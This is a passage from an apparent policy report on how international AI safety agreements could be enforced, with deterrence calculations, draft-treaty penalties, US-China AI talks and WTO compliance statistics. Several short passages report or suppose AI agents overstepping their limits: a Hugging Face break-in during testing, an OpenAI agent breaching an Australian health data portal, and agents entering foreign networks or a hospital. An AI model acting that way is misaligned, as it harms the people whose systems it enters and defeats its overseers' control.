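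In trade, by contrast, promises and enforcement became stronger together. Under the older trade system, a losing state could block a ruling against it, and governments used sanctions only once. When they agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made approval of retaliation automatic unless every member objects. Downs and colleagues believe the deeper cuts would have been impossible without this protection against cheating. On this view, penalties also help states that intend to comply, because a government can restrain its own companies more easily if it knows that a rival would be penalized for not doing the same.

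The trade example doesn't prove that penalties made the deeper promises possible, since growing trust could explain both. Some deep agreements also have no penalties, such as the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. Downs and colleagues hesitate to count such cases because the Soviet system collapsed, but the two governments signed that treaty four years before the Soviet Union dissolved.

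The evidence that some governments cheat is stronger. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s limited the size of warships, yet the Japanese cruiser *Atago* and the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* were each about 20 per cent larger than announced. Ambiguous treaty language does not explain an excess that large. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged a response to the ones it knew about.

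### When breaking a promise pays

Japan had little to fear because the United States was unlikely to notice a breach and unlikely to punish one. A simple condition from the economics of crime combines the two. A state that weighs only costs and benefits will comply when:

gain from the breach ≤ probability of detection × penalty

Suppose several states have promised to make companies test every frontier model for three months before release. One government considers letting its leading company skip the test, which would be worth $2 billion to the country. If reviewers have a 40 per cent chance of finding out, the penalty must be at least $5 billion to offset the gain, because 40 per cent of $5 billion is $2 billion. The table shows what happens when the details change.

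| Situation | Chance of detection | Penalty in today's money | Expected penalty | Does the $2 billion breach pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty just large enough | 40% | $5 billion | $2 billion | No |
| Better detection | 80% | $5 billion | $4 billion | No |
| Penalty limited to the victims' loss | 40% | $1 billion | $0.4 billion | Yes |
| Same limit, certain detection | 100% | $1 billion | $1 billion | Yes |
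| $5 billion penalty, five years late | 40% | $3.9 billion | $1.6 billion | Yes |
| Double penalty, but the government hides more | 15% | $10 billion | $1.5 billion | Yes |

In the third row, foreign companies that waited for their own tests lost $1 billion in sales, and the treaty limits the penalty to that loss, much as World Trade Organization rules limit retaliation. Even if detection were certain, the penalty would not deter the government, which would pay $1 billion of its $2 billion gain and keep the rest. Downs and colleagues argue that a penalty must cost the violator at least what it could gain, regardless of the victim's loss, though they accept that this may be unfair.

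Limiting penalties to the loss a breach causes is defensible in trade, because a country that gains more from the breach than its partners lose can compensate them and still come out ahead. This reasoning fits AI safety poorly, because an untested model can endanger many countries without harming anyone that year. Those countries could prove no loss, so the penalty would be zero.

The fifth row assumes that money loses 5 per cent of its value with each year of delay. Delay matters even more if the breach continues. If skipping tests is worth $2 billion a year, the government gains $10 billion before the ruling is issued, and only a penalty of $25 billion or more would deter it. A minister who expects to leave office in two years may not care about the penalty.

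The last row gives a numerical example of the main worry about penalties from the previous section. The treaty doubles the fine, but officials become secretive enough that the expected penalty falls. How far secrecy reduces detection depends on where reviewers get their facts. A body that relies on a government's own reports loses more information by frightening that government than a body with independent evidence does. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that governments ignore rules that aren't enforced, and that enforcement without verification invites covert evasion.

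Wrongful findings also weaken deterrence. If reviewers would punish a compliant state 10 per cent of the time, perhaps because the commitment is vague, breaking the commitment raises the risk of punishment by only 30 percentage points, from 10 to 40 per cent. The penalty needed to deter a violation then rises from $5 billion to about $6.7 billion. Even people who care only about punishment therefore have a reason to want clear wording.

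Downs and colleagues use a different model, which leaves out the chance of detection, to show why deeper promises need stronger penalties. Two countries with tariffs of 100 per cent agree to cut them by the same amount. If one cheats, the other suspends the agreement for a time. Deeper cuts bring more benefit, but the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit. With the future discounted by about 5 per cent per period, a two-period suspension is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even a permanent suspension cannot sustain a cut of more than 37.19 per cent.

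The ceiling exists because states give so little weight to distant losses. At that discount rate, losing the treaty's benefits forever is as bad for a cheating state as losing nineteen periods of them at once (0.95 divided by 0.05). If one period of cheating is worth more than that, threatening to end the treaty will not prevent it. The exact percentages depend on the model's assumptions, but the problem is general. For the most demanding AI commitments, states would need to threaten more than ending the agreement, such as cutting off access to chips or markets.

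The case for penalties depends on governments being tempted to exploit one another. Downs and colleagues concede that their argument largely fails if that temptation is rare. Some AI commitments involve little temptation. For example, once most countries use the same form for incident reports, no country gains by using another. The temptation is greater with a commitment to delay releasing a powerful model, because a country may gain by releasing early whether or not its rivals wait.

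### A treaty text with penalties

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California published a draft of such a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They want governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. Their draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ computing operations, about a quarter of what they estimate the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could later admit others. A technical body would coordinate compliance checks.

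Under Article XI, any party can complain about any other. Suppose Canada suspects that a member is training a forbidden model. It notifies that government, the Council and the director-general of the technical body. The accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If Canada is not satisfied, it can ask the Council to help settle the matter and request a challenge inspection, which is a visit to a suspected site at short notice. The Council can ask the technical body for more documents or hold closed meetings with experts.

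If the Council decides that a state committed a violation, it can require that state to accept extra monitoring or restrictions, or to give up AI hardware. It can also call for sanctions and recommend the "protective actions" described in Article XII, but it depends on other governments to carry these out.

Much of this procedure comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention:

- Article IX of the Convention gives governments up to ten days to answer a request for clarification, which the draft shortens to five. It also provides the model for challenge inspections.
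- Article XIV lets the Convention's own Executive Council help settle disputes.
- Article XII allows recommendations of collective measures, including sanctions, after serious violations, and the referral of grave cases to the United Nations.

The protective actions go far beyond the Convention. A party could sabotage a project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its facility if there is credible evidence that anyone, including a state outside the agreement, is building superintelligence or is about to. Except in an emergency, parties should first try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The attacking state must publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and must stop once the threat has gone. Other parties promise not to retaliate. The Council reviews each action and can penalise a state that attacked without good cause.

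Scher and colleagues argue that states would defend themselves anyway, and that written limits make abuse less likely. But a state outside the treaty has not promised not to retaliate, and it may have nuclear weapons. The legal basis is also doubtful, because the UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers dispute whether this covers a strike against a danger that has not yet materialised.

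A Council of two rivals might also fail to act. Challenge inspections require consensus, so while the United States and China are the only members, either could block an inspection of itself. The United States and Russia had a similar arrangement under their New START arms control treaty, which left disputes to a joint commission that decided by consensus (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). By January 2023, when Washington formally accused Moscow of non-compliance, the commission had not met for more than a year. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty the next month. The draft's main safeguard is that the United States and China would each run their own verification and receive everything the technical body collects. Each would know more about the other, but the Council would still be unlikely to condemn either country.

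### Losing access to markets

Trade restrictions are a less dangerous penalty. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries whose oversight of civilian AI meets an agreed minimum. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. The proposal resembles Belfield's plan for chip export bans, but uncertified countries would also lose customers.

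The organisation would certify a country's rules and regulators, leaving national regulators to deal with the companies. This should make it easier for a country to protect its frontier developers' secrets. Poorer states could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them. Military AI would stay outside the system.

Governments often fail to enforce sanctions fully because each hopes that others will bear the cost. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification, after a period of notice. A member that kept trading freely with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate. Governments would then need to coordinate to avoid enforcing the rules, rather than to enforce them.

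This penalty could meet the deterrence condition even when victims can prove only a small loss, because its size depends on how much the violator wants to trade. It could also begin as soon as a certificate lapses. But it is blunt, and every government would know that no board would cut off a large economy over a late incident report. Customs officers would also struggle to tell which products involved uncertified AI, now that programmers and designers use AI in ordinary work.

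The final penalty would be more credible if smaller steps came before it. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) suggests a sequence for a body that oversees computing power. The body would first require a state in breach to fix the problem and accept closer monitoring. If the breach continued, it would suspend the state's certification and restrict its use of approved computing infrastructure. For serious or repeated violations, it would refer the state to an international enforcement body, and other governments could respond with export controls. The first step resembles what a recommending panel would do, so a government that fell short only because it lacked staff would have a chance to comply before being punished.

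Another approach is to stop a breach before the developer profits from it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes could pause the development of a model that poses unacceptable risks. Because a pause removes the gain from a breach, a smaller penalty would be enough. But governments would still have to enforce the pause, and the institutes would have to justify it with imperfect tests. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knew how to make such tests valid, reliable and comprehensive, and a company facing billions in losses would challenge the tests first.

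### How a finding reaches the Security Council

Several AI proposals borrow their last step from the IAEA's system, which divides the work among three groups. Inspectors and other technical staff establish the facts. The Board of Governors, made up of 35 governments, judges whether the state has broken its obligations. If the Board refers the case to the UN Security Council, the Council decides whether to impose sanctions or authorise force.

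The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has a similar structure. Its inspectors report to an Executive Council of 41 governments, and the members can suspend a state's rights or bring a grave case to the United Nations.

This division protects the inspectors, who can report that equipment is missing without deciding whether a country deserves sanctions. But each further decision lowers the chance of a penalty. Suppose inspectors have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a breach, the Board has a 50 per cent chance of referring it, and the Security Council has a 25 per cent chance of acting on the referral. The chance of punishment is then 10 per cent, so the penalty would have to be $20 billion to deter the $2 billion breach.

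The full process, from detection to penalties, worked for a while against Iran. An exiled opposition group exposed secret nuclear work in 2002, IAEA inspections confirmed violations, and in 2006 the agency's Board referred the case to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its programme and extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief, as Wasil and colleagues recount. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, although IAEA reports showed that Iran was complying. Iran then gradually stopped complying. This is consistent with the arithmetic of wrongful findings, since punishing a state that complies removes its reason to continue.

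### Vetoes and withdrawal

Critics of referral to the Security Council point to Syria, whose ally Russia can veto the Council's resolutions. In 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus and an American threat of force, Russia and the United States agreed that Syria should give up its chemical weapons. The Council made this binding, and inspectors oversaw the removal of the declared stockpile. Investigators from the UN and the chemical weapons organisation later blamed Syrian government forces for further attacks. Russia and China vetoed sanctions in February 2017. That November, weeks after the investigators attributed another sarin attack to the Syrian government, Russia vetoed an extension of their mandate, which ended the investigation.

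North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and the IAEA Board referred it to the Security Council that year. The Council imposed sanctions in October 2006, after the country's first nuclear test, but they did not stop the nuclear programme. A delay of more than three years would span several generations of frontier AI models.

Supporters of penalties have answers to both problems, some better than others. One is to let a body impose penalties that no single country can veto. After the vetoes over Syria, members of the chemical weapons organisation voted to let its staff identify attackers, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. Both decisions were useful, but losing its vote is a minor penalty for a government fighting a civil war.

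A better answer is to have penalties take effect unless the Security Council votes to stop them. Under the 2015 Iran deal, UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could veto their return. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, and the sanctions returned that September. Russia and China objected and refused to recognise them, however, and a penalty is much weaker when large economies ignore it.

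Scher and colleagues would require twelve months' notice of withdrawal, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A departing state would have to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips, and would remain exposed to protective actions. A government determined to leave might ignore these rules. Their more robust suggestions are to fit chips with locks that need regular approval from several governments, or to put important data centres in third countries that could shut them down. Such measures would have to be in place before any country wanted to leave.

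Force remains the last resort, and it can destroy the evidence a reviewer needs. Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA within weeks, so inspectors knew less about the programme than before the strikes.

Even an unreliable chain may deter a small country that has no protector on the Security Council. It cannot deter the United States or China, because each can veto any measure against itself. A penalty against either would have to come from states that can act without the Council's permission. The Netherlands, for instance, could withhold the machines needed to make the most advanced chips, but it would risk retaliation from a much larger economy.

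## The case that the leading AI states will not accept review

Proposals for panels and for penalties both need the most important governments to join. Sceptics expect the United States and China to refuse. Many do not object to review in principle but think diplomats should spend their time on arrangements the two governments will accept.

### Why a leading state would refuse

American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the most capable models. On 20 November 2026, President Trump described the two countries as the only leading players, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). A review body without the two countries could examine other countries' incident reporting thoroughly and still have little effect on the models that worry people.

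Both governments also treat AI as a source of national power. "Whoever wins SI wins," Trump said at the same press conference, using the initials of "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he also said he would not let American companies build data centres abroad. That policy would rule out placing important data centres in third countries as a safeguard. World Journal's *貝森特：別對美中AI監管抱持幻想* reports that in June his administration stopped foreign citizens from using two of Anthropic's models for several weeks.

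Inspection also exposes secrets. To judge whether a company tested a model properly, an inspector may need to know how the company trained it and where its safeguards fail. World Journal reported that the US government accuses Chinese developers of industrial-scale "distillation", which means copying American models by training their own on the answers those models give. If US officials believe that a rival can copy a model from its answers alone, they are unlikely to let international inspectors examine its internal workings.

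The United States accepts foreign inspectors at private plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But in 1998 Congress allowed the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds, and prohibited sending samples to laboratories abroad.

Finally, no state has to join a treaty, and most treaties let members leave. China refused to take part in an arbitration over the South China Sea and rejected the binding ruling in 2016. The United States did not appear for its Universal Periodic Review in November 2025, although the reviewers could only make recommendations. Its absence weakens the view that governments accept scrutiny as long as it cannot bind them. Three smaller states that signed the September Call, Finland, Estonia and Latvia, recently withdrew from the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines because they feared Russia.

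These are good reasons to expect resistance, but both governments accept some kinds of review. China takes part in the Universal Periodic Review, and both countries undergo the Trade Policy Review. Neither process gives outsiders access to military or commercial secrets.

### What the two governments say

American officials have explicitly rejected international control of AI. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, wrote in September 2026 that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI.

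Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, who leads the AI talks with China, holds companies responsible for their own systems. In the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, he blames OpenAI's management for the Hugging Face break-in and says laboratories can slow down whenever they like. The voluntary White House accord fits this approach.

Trump has been less consistent. In September he said that the United States did not want to "integrate" its AI plans with China's and wanted to keep its lead, according to Zaobao's *中美同意建立AI对话机制*. On 20 November he announced that he and Xi Jinping would do "some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ called this a new move and noted that he had given no details or timetable. He made the announcement while facing criticism over growing technology outages at home, so American policy may shift faster after incidents than sceptics assume. But an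 arrangement between only the two countries would leave little room for a reviewer from a third.

Chinese officials speak more warmly about international governance. On 28 September a reporter asked the foreign ministry whether the new arrangement with Washington changed China's position. Spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel for building a fair system of global AI governance, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

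None of these statements commits China to letting anyone check its conduct. China could prefer the UN and still refuse inspectors, especially since it has a veto in the Security Council.

China has also promoted its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025 with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. It apparently existed by September 2026, because the reporter who questioned Guo mentioned that China had recently founded an international organisation for AI cooperation. The 2025 proposal was for a forum where countries, particularly poorer ones, could share technology and bring their rules and technical standards closer together. It included no procedure for reviewing members. Members could add one and use the shared standards to assess compliance, but the original plan resembles a development agency more than the International Atomic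 Energy Agency.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

The two governments made their main agreement on AI during Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, and each published its own account. According to the Chinese account, carried in CCTV News' *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), they agreed to establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, hold the next session in November, and set up a communication channel for AI incidents.

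The American version, which Stan quotes, is nearly the same, except that the next exchange was due "by" November. The White House also named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and claimed that both leaders had agreed to use that term. China's foreign ministry politely avoided adopting it. According to Zaobao, the ministry responded that it respected the American wording and that countries could discuss the matter further.

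The first session had taken place a few days before the summit, during trade talks in New York and Washington. He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, and Bessent lead the dialogue as part of their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The dialogue therefore has senior leaders who meet often, but it is also tied to trade disputes. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

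Neither government has said which incidents are serious enough for the channel or what each must tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). By 17 November, they had also not said who would staff it or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

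Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in the other country. But he thought both governments would first need rules requiring companies to report serious incidents to them, so that officials would have the information to pass on. They would then have to agree on a threshold and would probably need technical staff. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, suggested a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

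If an agent from a Chinese laboratory accidentally got into an American hospital's network, and officials in Beijing found out but said nothing, China would not clearly have broken a promise under the published terms. It agreed to set up a channel but not to report any particular incident. A duty to report within a fixed time would make that silence a violation. Even then, only the United States could complain, because other countries are outside the arrangement. They include Australia, whose government has said that an OpenAI agent breached one of its health data portals.

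A channel may also fail when relations are at their worst. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

The session promised for November had not yet taken place when the presidents met in Shenzhen. Officials had set it for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Bessent said beforehand that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). World Journal noted that he made no commitment to limit the technology's development.

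The summit produced a more specific promise, at least in the American account. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent describes an agreement that no major military operation should start unless a human is involved. Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower statement about nuclear weapons in 2024. An outside reviewer could do little to verify compliance with the new promise, because the evidence would be military secrets and the two governments have not defined "major" or "involved".

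Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the September results may be close to the most the US-China relationship allows. He argues that cooperation is harder because China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up. He still expects the talks to help each government understand the risks, according to VOA. If the joint guardrails became written commitments, his view would turn out to be too pessimistic, but so far they have only been announced.

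### What sceptics would use instead

National law is the most obvious substitute for international review, because it binds companies directly and needs no foreign inspectors. The EU's AI Act, which the commissioner Henna Virkkunen considers sufficient, also covers American and Chinese companies that put their models on the European market. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, and the European Commission can fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The Commission can therefore learn about an American model without a treaty with the United States.

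But the Hugging Face break-in began during a test. It is unclear how far the Act covers a model that a company is still testing in California and may never sell in Europe. The Commission also does not judge whether the American or Chinese government has kept its promises to other states.

Kushe and Mugdha (2025), in *Why Free Trade Agreements are the Best Bet*, call a global AI treaty "improbable, if not impossible" because the United States, the European Union and China regulate so differently. They propose that governments write AI rules into bilateral trade deals instead. In 2020, Australia and Singapore signed the first deal with a separate article on AI. By late 2025, 18 agreements had provisions on AI, but most of these provisions only committed countries to make an effort.

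Kushe and Mugdha want timetables for turning such promises into binding ones, and a duty to notify partners of AI safety incidents that may cross borders. Each agreement would also have a standing committee that could interpret the terms, carry out joint audits and ensure compliance, which would make it a small review body. Their proposal therefore shows how review could start between willing partners more than it shows that governments can do without it.

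### Starting without the leading states

Supporters of a coalition accept that the United States and China may not join soon, and propose that other countries start without them. The six governments that signed the Paris call in November could begin by reviewing one another. They would have to decide what counts as a serious incident, train reviewers, and learn which questions get useful answers. If the United States or China later wanted an outside check on its guardrails, a tested procedure would already exist.

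To bring the leading AI states in sooner, the coalition would need to offer or withhold something they want, and its strongest lever is access to its markets. The Montreal Protocol is an encouraging precedent. Its members restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries that stayed out, and eventually every UN member joined. However, the United States was one of the largest producers and among the first to ratify, so the trade restrictions were not needed to bring in the leading power.

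An aviation dispute is closer to the situation in AI. In 2012 the EU extended its carbon market to flights to and from Europe, including those of foreign airlines. China barred its airlines from taking part without permission, and Congress passed a law to shield American airlines. That November, the European Commission proposed suspending the rule for flights to and from Europe. The EU's pressure still helped bring about a weaker global scheme in 2016. A coalition that shut out unreviewed AI could expect similar resistance, and its members depend on American chips, cloud computing and models.

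Shared evaluation is less confrontational. A developer could take one test that every member accepts instead of separate tests in Ottawa, Paris and The Hague. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Paris call, so they may see some advantage in this. But the US government could stop them, as it did for a time with Britain's AI Security Institute.

The coalition could also publish what it learns and criticise countries that stay out. The landmine treaty suggests that such pressure can work for a time. The United States never joined, but in 2014 it promised not to use anti-personnel mines outside the Korean peninsula. In 2024 it supplied them to Ukraine, when refusing would have been a military disadvantage.

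There is strong evidence that the American and Chinese governments would refuse to allow inspectors inside their countries' laboratories, but much weaker evidence that they would refuse milder forms of review. To rule those out, sceptics would have to show that both governments would refuse even to answer questions about their own rules, such as whether companies must report serious incidents. They would also have to show that a coalition of other states could not make the leading developers any safer.

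Supporters of a coalition would have to show that its pressure changes how developers test and contain models at home, rather than just leading them to make a safer version for export. They would also need members willing to lose access to American models if the United States retaliates. Neither the September Call nor the Paris call asks its signatories to take that risk.

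## How trade rulings work and how often states carry them out

The United States and China have already agreed to let outsiders judge their conduct in trade. Any other member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) can bring a trade complaint against them, and they cannot prevent a panel from ruling on it. Reich (2017), in *The effectiveness of the WTO dispute settlement system*, counted 573 requests to open WTO proceedings between 1995 and the end of 2016.

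Until 1995, a losing government could block a trade ruling. Comparing compliance before and after 1995 is the closest available test of whether governments obey rulings more often when they can't veto them.

### From complaint to retaliation

A dispute starts when one government asks another to discuss a measure, such as a tariff or a food safety rule, that it thinks breaks WTO rules. These talks produce an agreement in about a fifth of cases. Otherwise the complaining government can insist on the stages below.

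| Stage | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations | The two governments try to settle | 60 days, after which the complainant can ask for a panel |
| Choosing the panel | The governments agree on the panellists, or the WTO's director-general appoints them | 45 days |
| Panel | Usually three experts hear both governments and write a report | Six months as a rule, nine at most |
| Appeal | The Appellate Body reviews the panel's legal reasoning | 60 days as a rule, 90 at most |
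| Adoption | The members adopt the report unless all of them object | 60 days for a panel report, 30 after an appeal |
| Reasonable period | The losing government changes its measure | By agreement or arbitration, with a guideline of 15 months at most |
| Compliance panel | If the governments disagree about the change, a panel decides whether it is enough | 90 days |
| Arbitration on retaliation | Arbitrators decide how much trade the winner may restrict | 60 days from the end of the reasonable period |

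Reich calculates that a dispute should take about 12 months from the first request to adoption, or 15 if the panel needs extra time. An appeal raises the maximum to 18 or 19 months. Davey (2009) reports in *Compliance Problems in WTO Dispute Settlement* that panels typically overran their time limits by many months, while the Appellate Body usually met its own. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019.

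Adoption is the step that changed most in 1995. Stopping a report now requires all members to reject it, including the one that won the case. Reich notes that this almost never happens.

Adoption makes a panel's report binding, even though the panel formally only "recommends" that the losing government bring its measure into line with the rules. If the loser does nothing, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate.

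A panel's ruling settles whether a government's current policy breaks the rules but rarely specifies a new one (Davis 2016, *Deterring Disputes*). The losing government chooses the replacement, and the two governments may then argue about whether it goes far enough. The same argument would arise if a reviewer found a country's AI testing law too weak and its parliament then passed a slightly stronger one.

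The rules also set conflicting deadlines for the last two steps. The winning state is supposed to get permission to retaliate within 30 days of the end of the reasonable period, but a compliance panel has 90 days to decide whether the losing state has complied. Governments usually solve this by agreeing in each dispute to wait for the panel's decision.

Retaliation normally means higher tariffs on the losing state's goods. Davey found that governments had retaliated in only four disputes by early 2009. The threat of retaliation can be enough to make a state comply. In December 2003, President George W. Bush withdrew steel tariffs that the WTO had found illegal, shortly before the European Union was due to retaliate. Davey thinks the threat seemed to play a major role.

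### Why delay pays

WTO remedies are meant to restore the balance of market access between members, so a government that loses a case must stop breaking the rules but does not have to compensate other members for trade they have already lost. African governments proposed financial compensation in 2002, but members never agreed on a reform.

Suppose an illegal tariff costs a neighbouring country's exporters $100 million a year. Even if everyone keeps to the time limits, it can take 19 months for a ruling to be adopted, followed by 15 months for the reasonable period, three for a compliance panel and two for arbitration. By then the exporters have lost about $325 million, which the government that imposed the tariff doesn't have to repay. If it drops the tariff just before retaliation begins, it faces no penalty for breaking the rules for more than three years.

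Reich adds that a government's reputation for stalling makes every case against it more expensive. Other governments may then accept a poor compromise or not complain at all.

Reich's evidence of stalling comes from compliance panels, which issued 36 reports between 1995 and 2016. In 33 of them, the panel found that the government had not fully complied. Reich doubts that all of these governments had honestly misunderstood the ruling. The count of 33 is weaker evidence than it seems, because few governments would bring a second case unless they expected to win it. Stronger evidence is that 21 of the 33 cases also led to a request for permission to retaliate, which suggests that the losing government knew what the ruling required and would not or could not do it.

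Delay can also remove most of the benefit of compliance. Davey found that governments that lost disputes over emergency import restrictions usually withdrew the restrictions by the deadline, which counts as a success in the statistics, but many of the restrictions had by then lasted for all or most of the time the governments had planned.

The losing government can offer compensation while it delays, usually lower tariffs on other goods. The rules set aside 20 days for negotiating compensation, but governments seldom use it. Davey suggests calculating the value of the harm earlier, so that the talks start from a figure, but accepts that the offending government would still have to agree.

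Remedies of this kind would work even less well for AI than for trade. Trade can resume once a government removes a tariff. But if a government let a company release a model without the tests it had promised other states, a ruling three years later could only require tests for the next model.

### When the loser could block a report

Under the older system, based on the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), members also set up panels, but they adopted a report only by consensus, so the losing member could block it.

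Hudec, Kennedy and Sgarbossa (1993), in *A Statistical Profile of GATT Dispute Settlement Cases*, traced all 207 complaints that governments made between 1948 and 1989 to find out what happened to the valid ones. They counted as valid the complaints that a panel or the members upheld, those that the accused government settled or conceded, and nine that looked sound but that the complainant had abandoned because it saw no hope of success.

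That gave them 139 valid complaints with a known result. In 60 per cent of these, the complainant received full satisfaction, usually because the other government removed the measure. In 29 per cent, the government made a significant but incomplete change. The other 12 per cent failed. (The shares add up to 101 because of rounding.)

The success rate depends partly on how many abandoned complaints were valid. Governments gave up 27 complaints in discouraging circumstances, and Hudec and colleagues left out 18 of them because too little information survived to judge whether they were valid. If all 18 were valid, the share of full and partial successes would fall from 88 to 78 per cent.

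Either figure is high for a system with a veto, possibly because losing can be useful to a government. Hudec and colleagues suggest that a government may prefer a clear defeat to a settlement because it can then blame GATT law for a change that a powerful industry opposes. A panel that can only make recommendations could offer some of the same political cover.

The success rate fell as governments used the system more. They filed 115 complaints in the 1980s, compared with 92 in the previous three decades combined. The share of valid complaints that fully or partly succeeded dropped from 97 to 81 per cent. Hudec and colleagues call the early record "somewhat artificial", because the people who ran the young system avoided cases they could not win. By the 1980s governments were challenging measures with strong political support at home. Some accused governments blocked the rulings, and others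 used trade restrictions to force a complainant to give in.

Most of the failures in the 1980s involved the United States, the European Community (the EU's predecessor) or Canada. Hudec and colleagues mainly blame American behaviour, which they link to pressure from Congress for a more aggressive trade policy.

### After the veto disappeared

Davey reports a compliance rate of 83 per cent for the WTO's first ten years. This includes governments that complied late, and only about 60 per cent of cases ended in compliance by the deadline. He considers the overall rate very good for disputes between states, and cites a study that found 68 per cent compliance in a sample of cases at the International Court of Justice.

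The 83 per cent also does not measure how much changed. Many disputes concern extra duties on imports that a government considers unfairly cheap or subsidised. Governments that lost such disputes usually kept the duty in modified form, and about half of these modifications made no significant difference to what importers paid.

Reich estimated compliance by counting how often winners asked for permission to retaliate, assuming that a winner who was still dissatisfied would ask. He did not examine what each government did. Between 1995 and 2015, panels found a violation in 141 disputes, and winners asked to retaliate in 27 of them. On this measure, governments complied in about 80 per cent of those disputes.

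The shortcut misses cases in which the winner gives up or decides that retaliation would do it more harm than good. It also makes some countries look better than they are. Reich found no request to retaliate against China and concluded that its record seemed perfect. But Yildirim's *Dispute Settlement Compliance Dataset (DISCOD)* (2019) lists two rulings against China, on electronic payments and on chicken, as not carried out.

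Yildirim looked for the law or decision each government used to respond to rulings against it in trade disputes from 1995 to 2016. A new law, a settlement or the expiry of the challenged measure counts as compliance. The dataset gives no overall compliance rate, but it labels only about one entry in fifteen as non-compliance, which implies a rate above 90 per cent.

The implied rate is higher than Reich's partly because Yildirim leaves out disputes about laws that affect many industries at once. Those disputes produced at least 12 of the 38 requests to retaliate in Reich's count. (Each winner of a dispute could make its own request.) Yildirim also lists each complainant separately, so Bush's withdrawal of the steel tariffs counts as eight successes. The dataset's standard for resolving a dispute can also be lenient. It counts a 2003 European directive as compliance with the rulings on hormone-treated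 beef, whereas Davey wrote in 2009 that nearly nine years of retaliation had not changed EU policy.

*Legalization and Compliance*, a more pessimistic study, finds that a ruling's content affects whether governments comply, independently of the economic or political stakes. It describes "systematic noncompliance" at the WTO as a sign of declining support that threatens the organisation's future.

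### Who complies, and with what

Compliance differs more between countries than most of these averages differ from each other. In Reich's data, 75 complainants won against the United States, and 26 of them, about one in three, later asked to retaliate. Only one of the 52 that won against developing countries did so. Davey found that developed countries complied by the deadline in half of their cases, and developing countries in more than 80 per cent.

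These figures support the sceptics' view that powerful states feel freer to ignore a ruling, although they also show that most states that won cases against the United States never asked to retaliate. For an AI review body, the average compliance rate across all members would matter less than the compliance of the few states with frontier developers.

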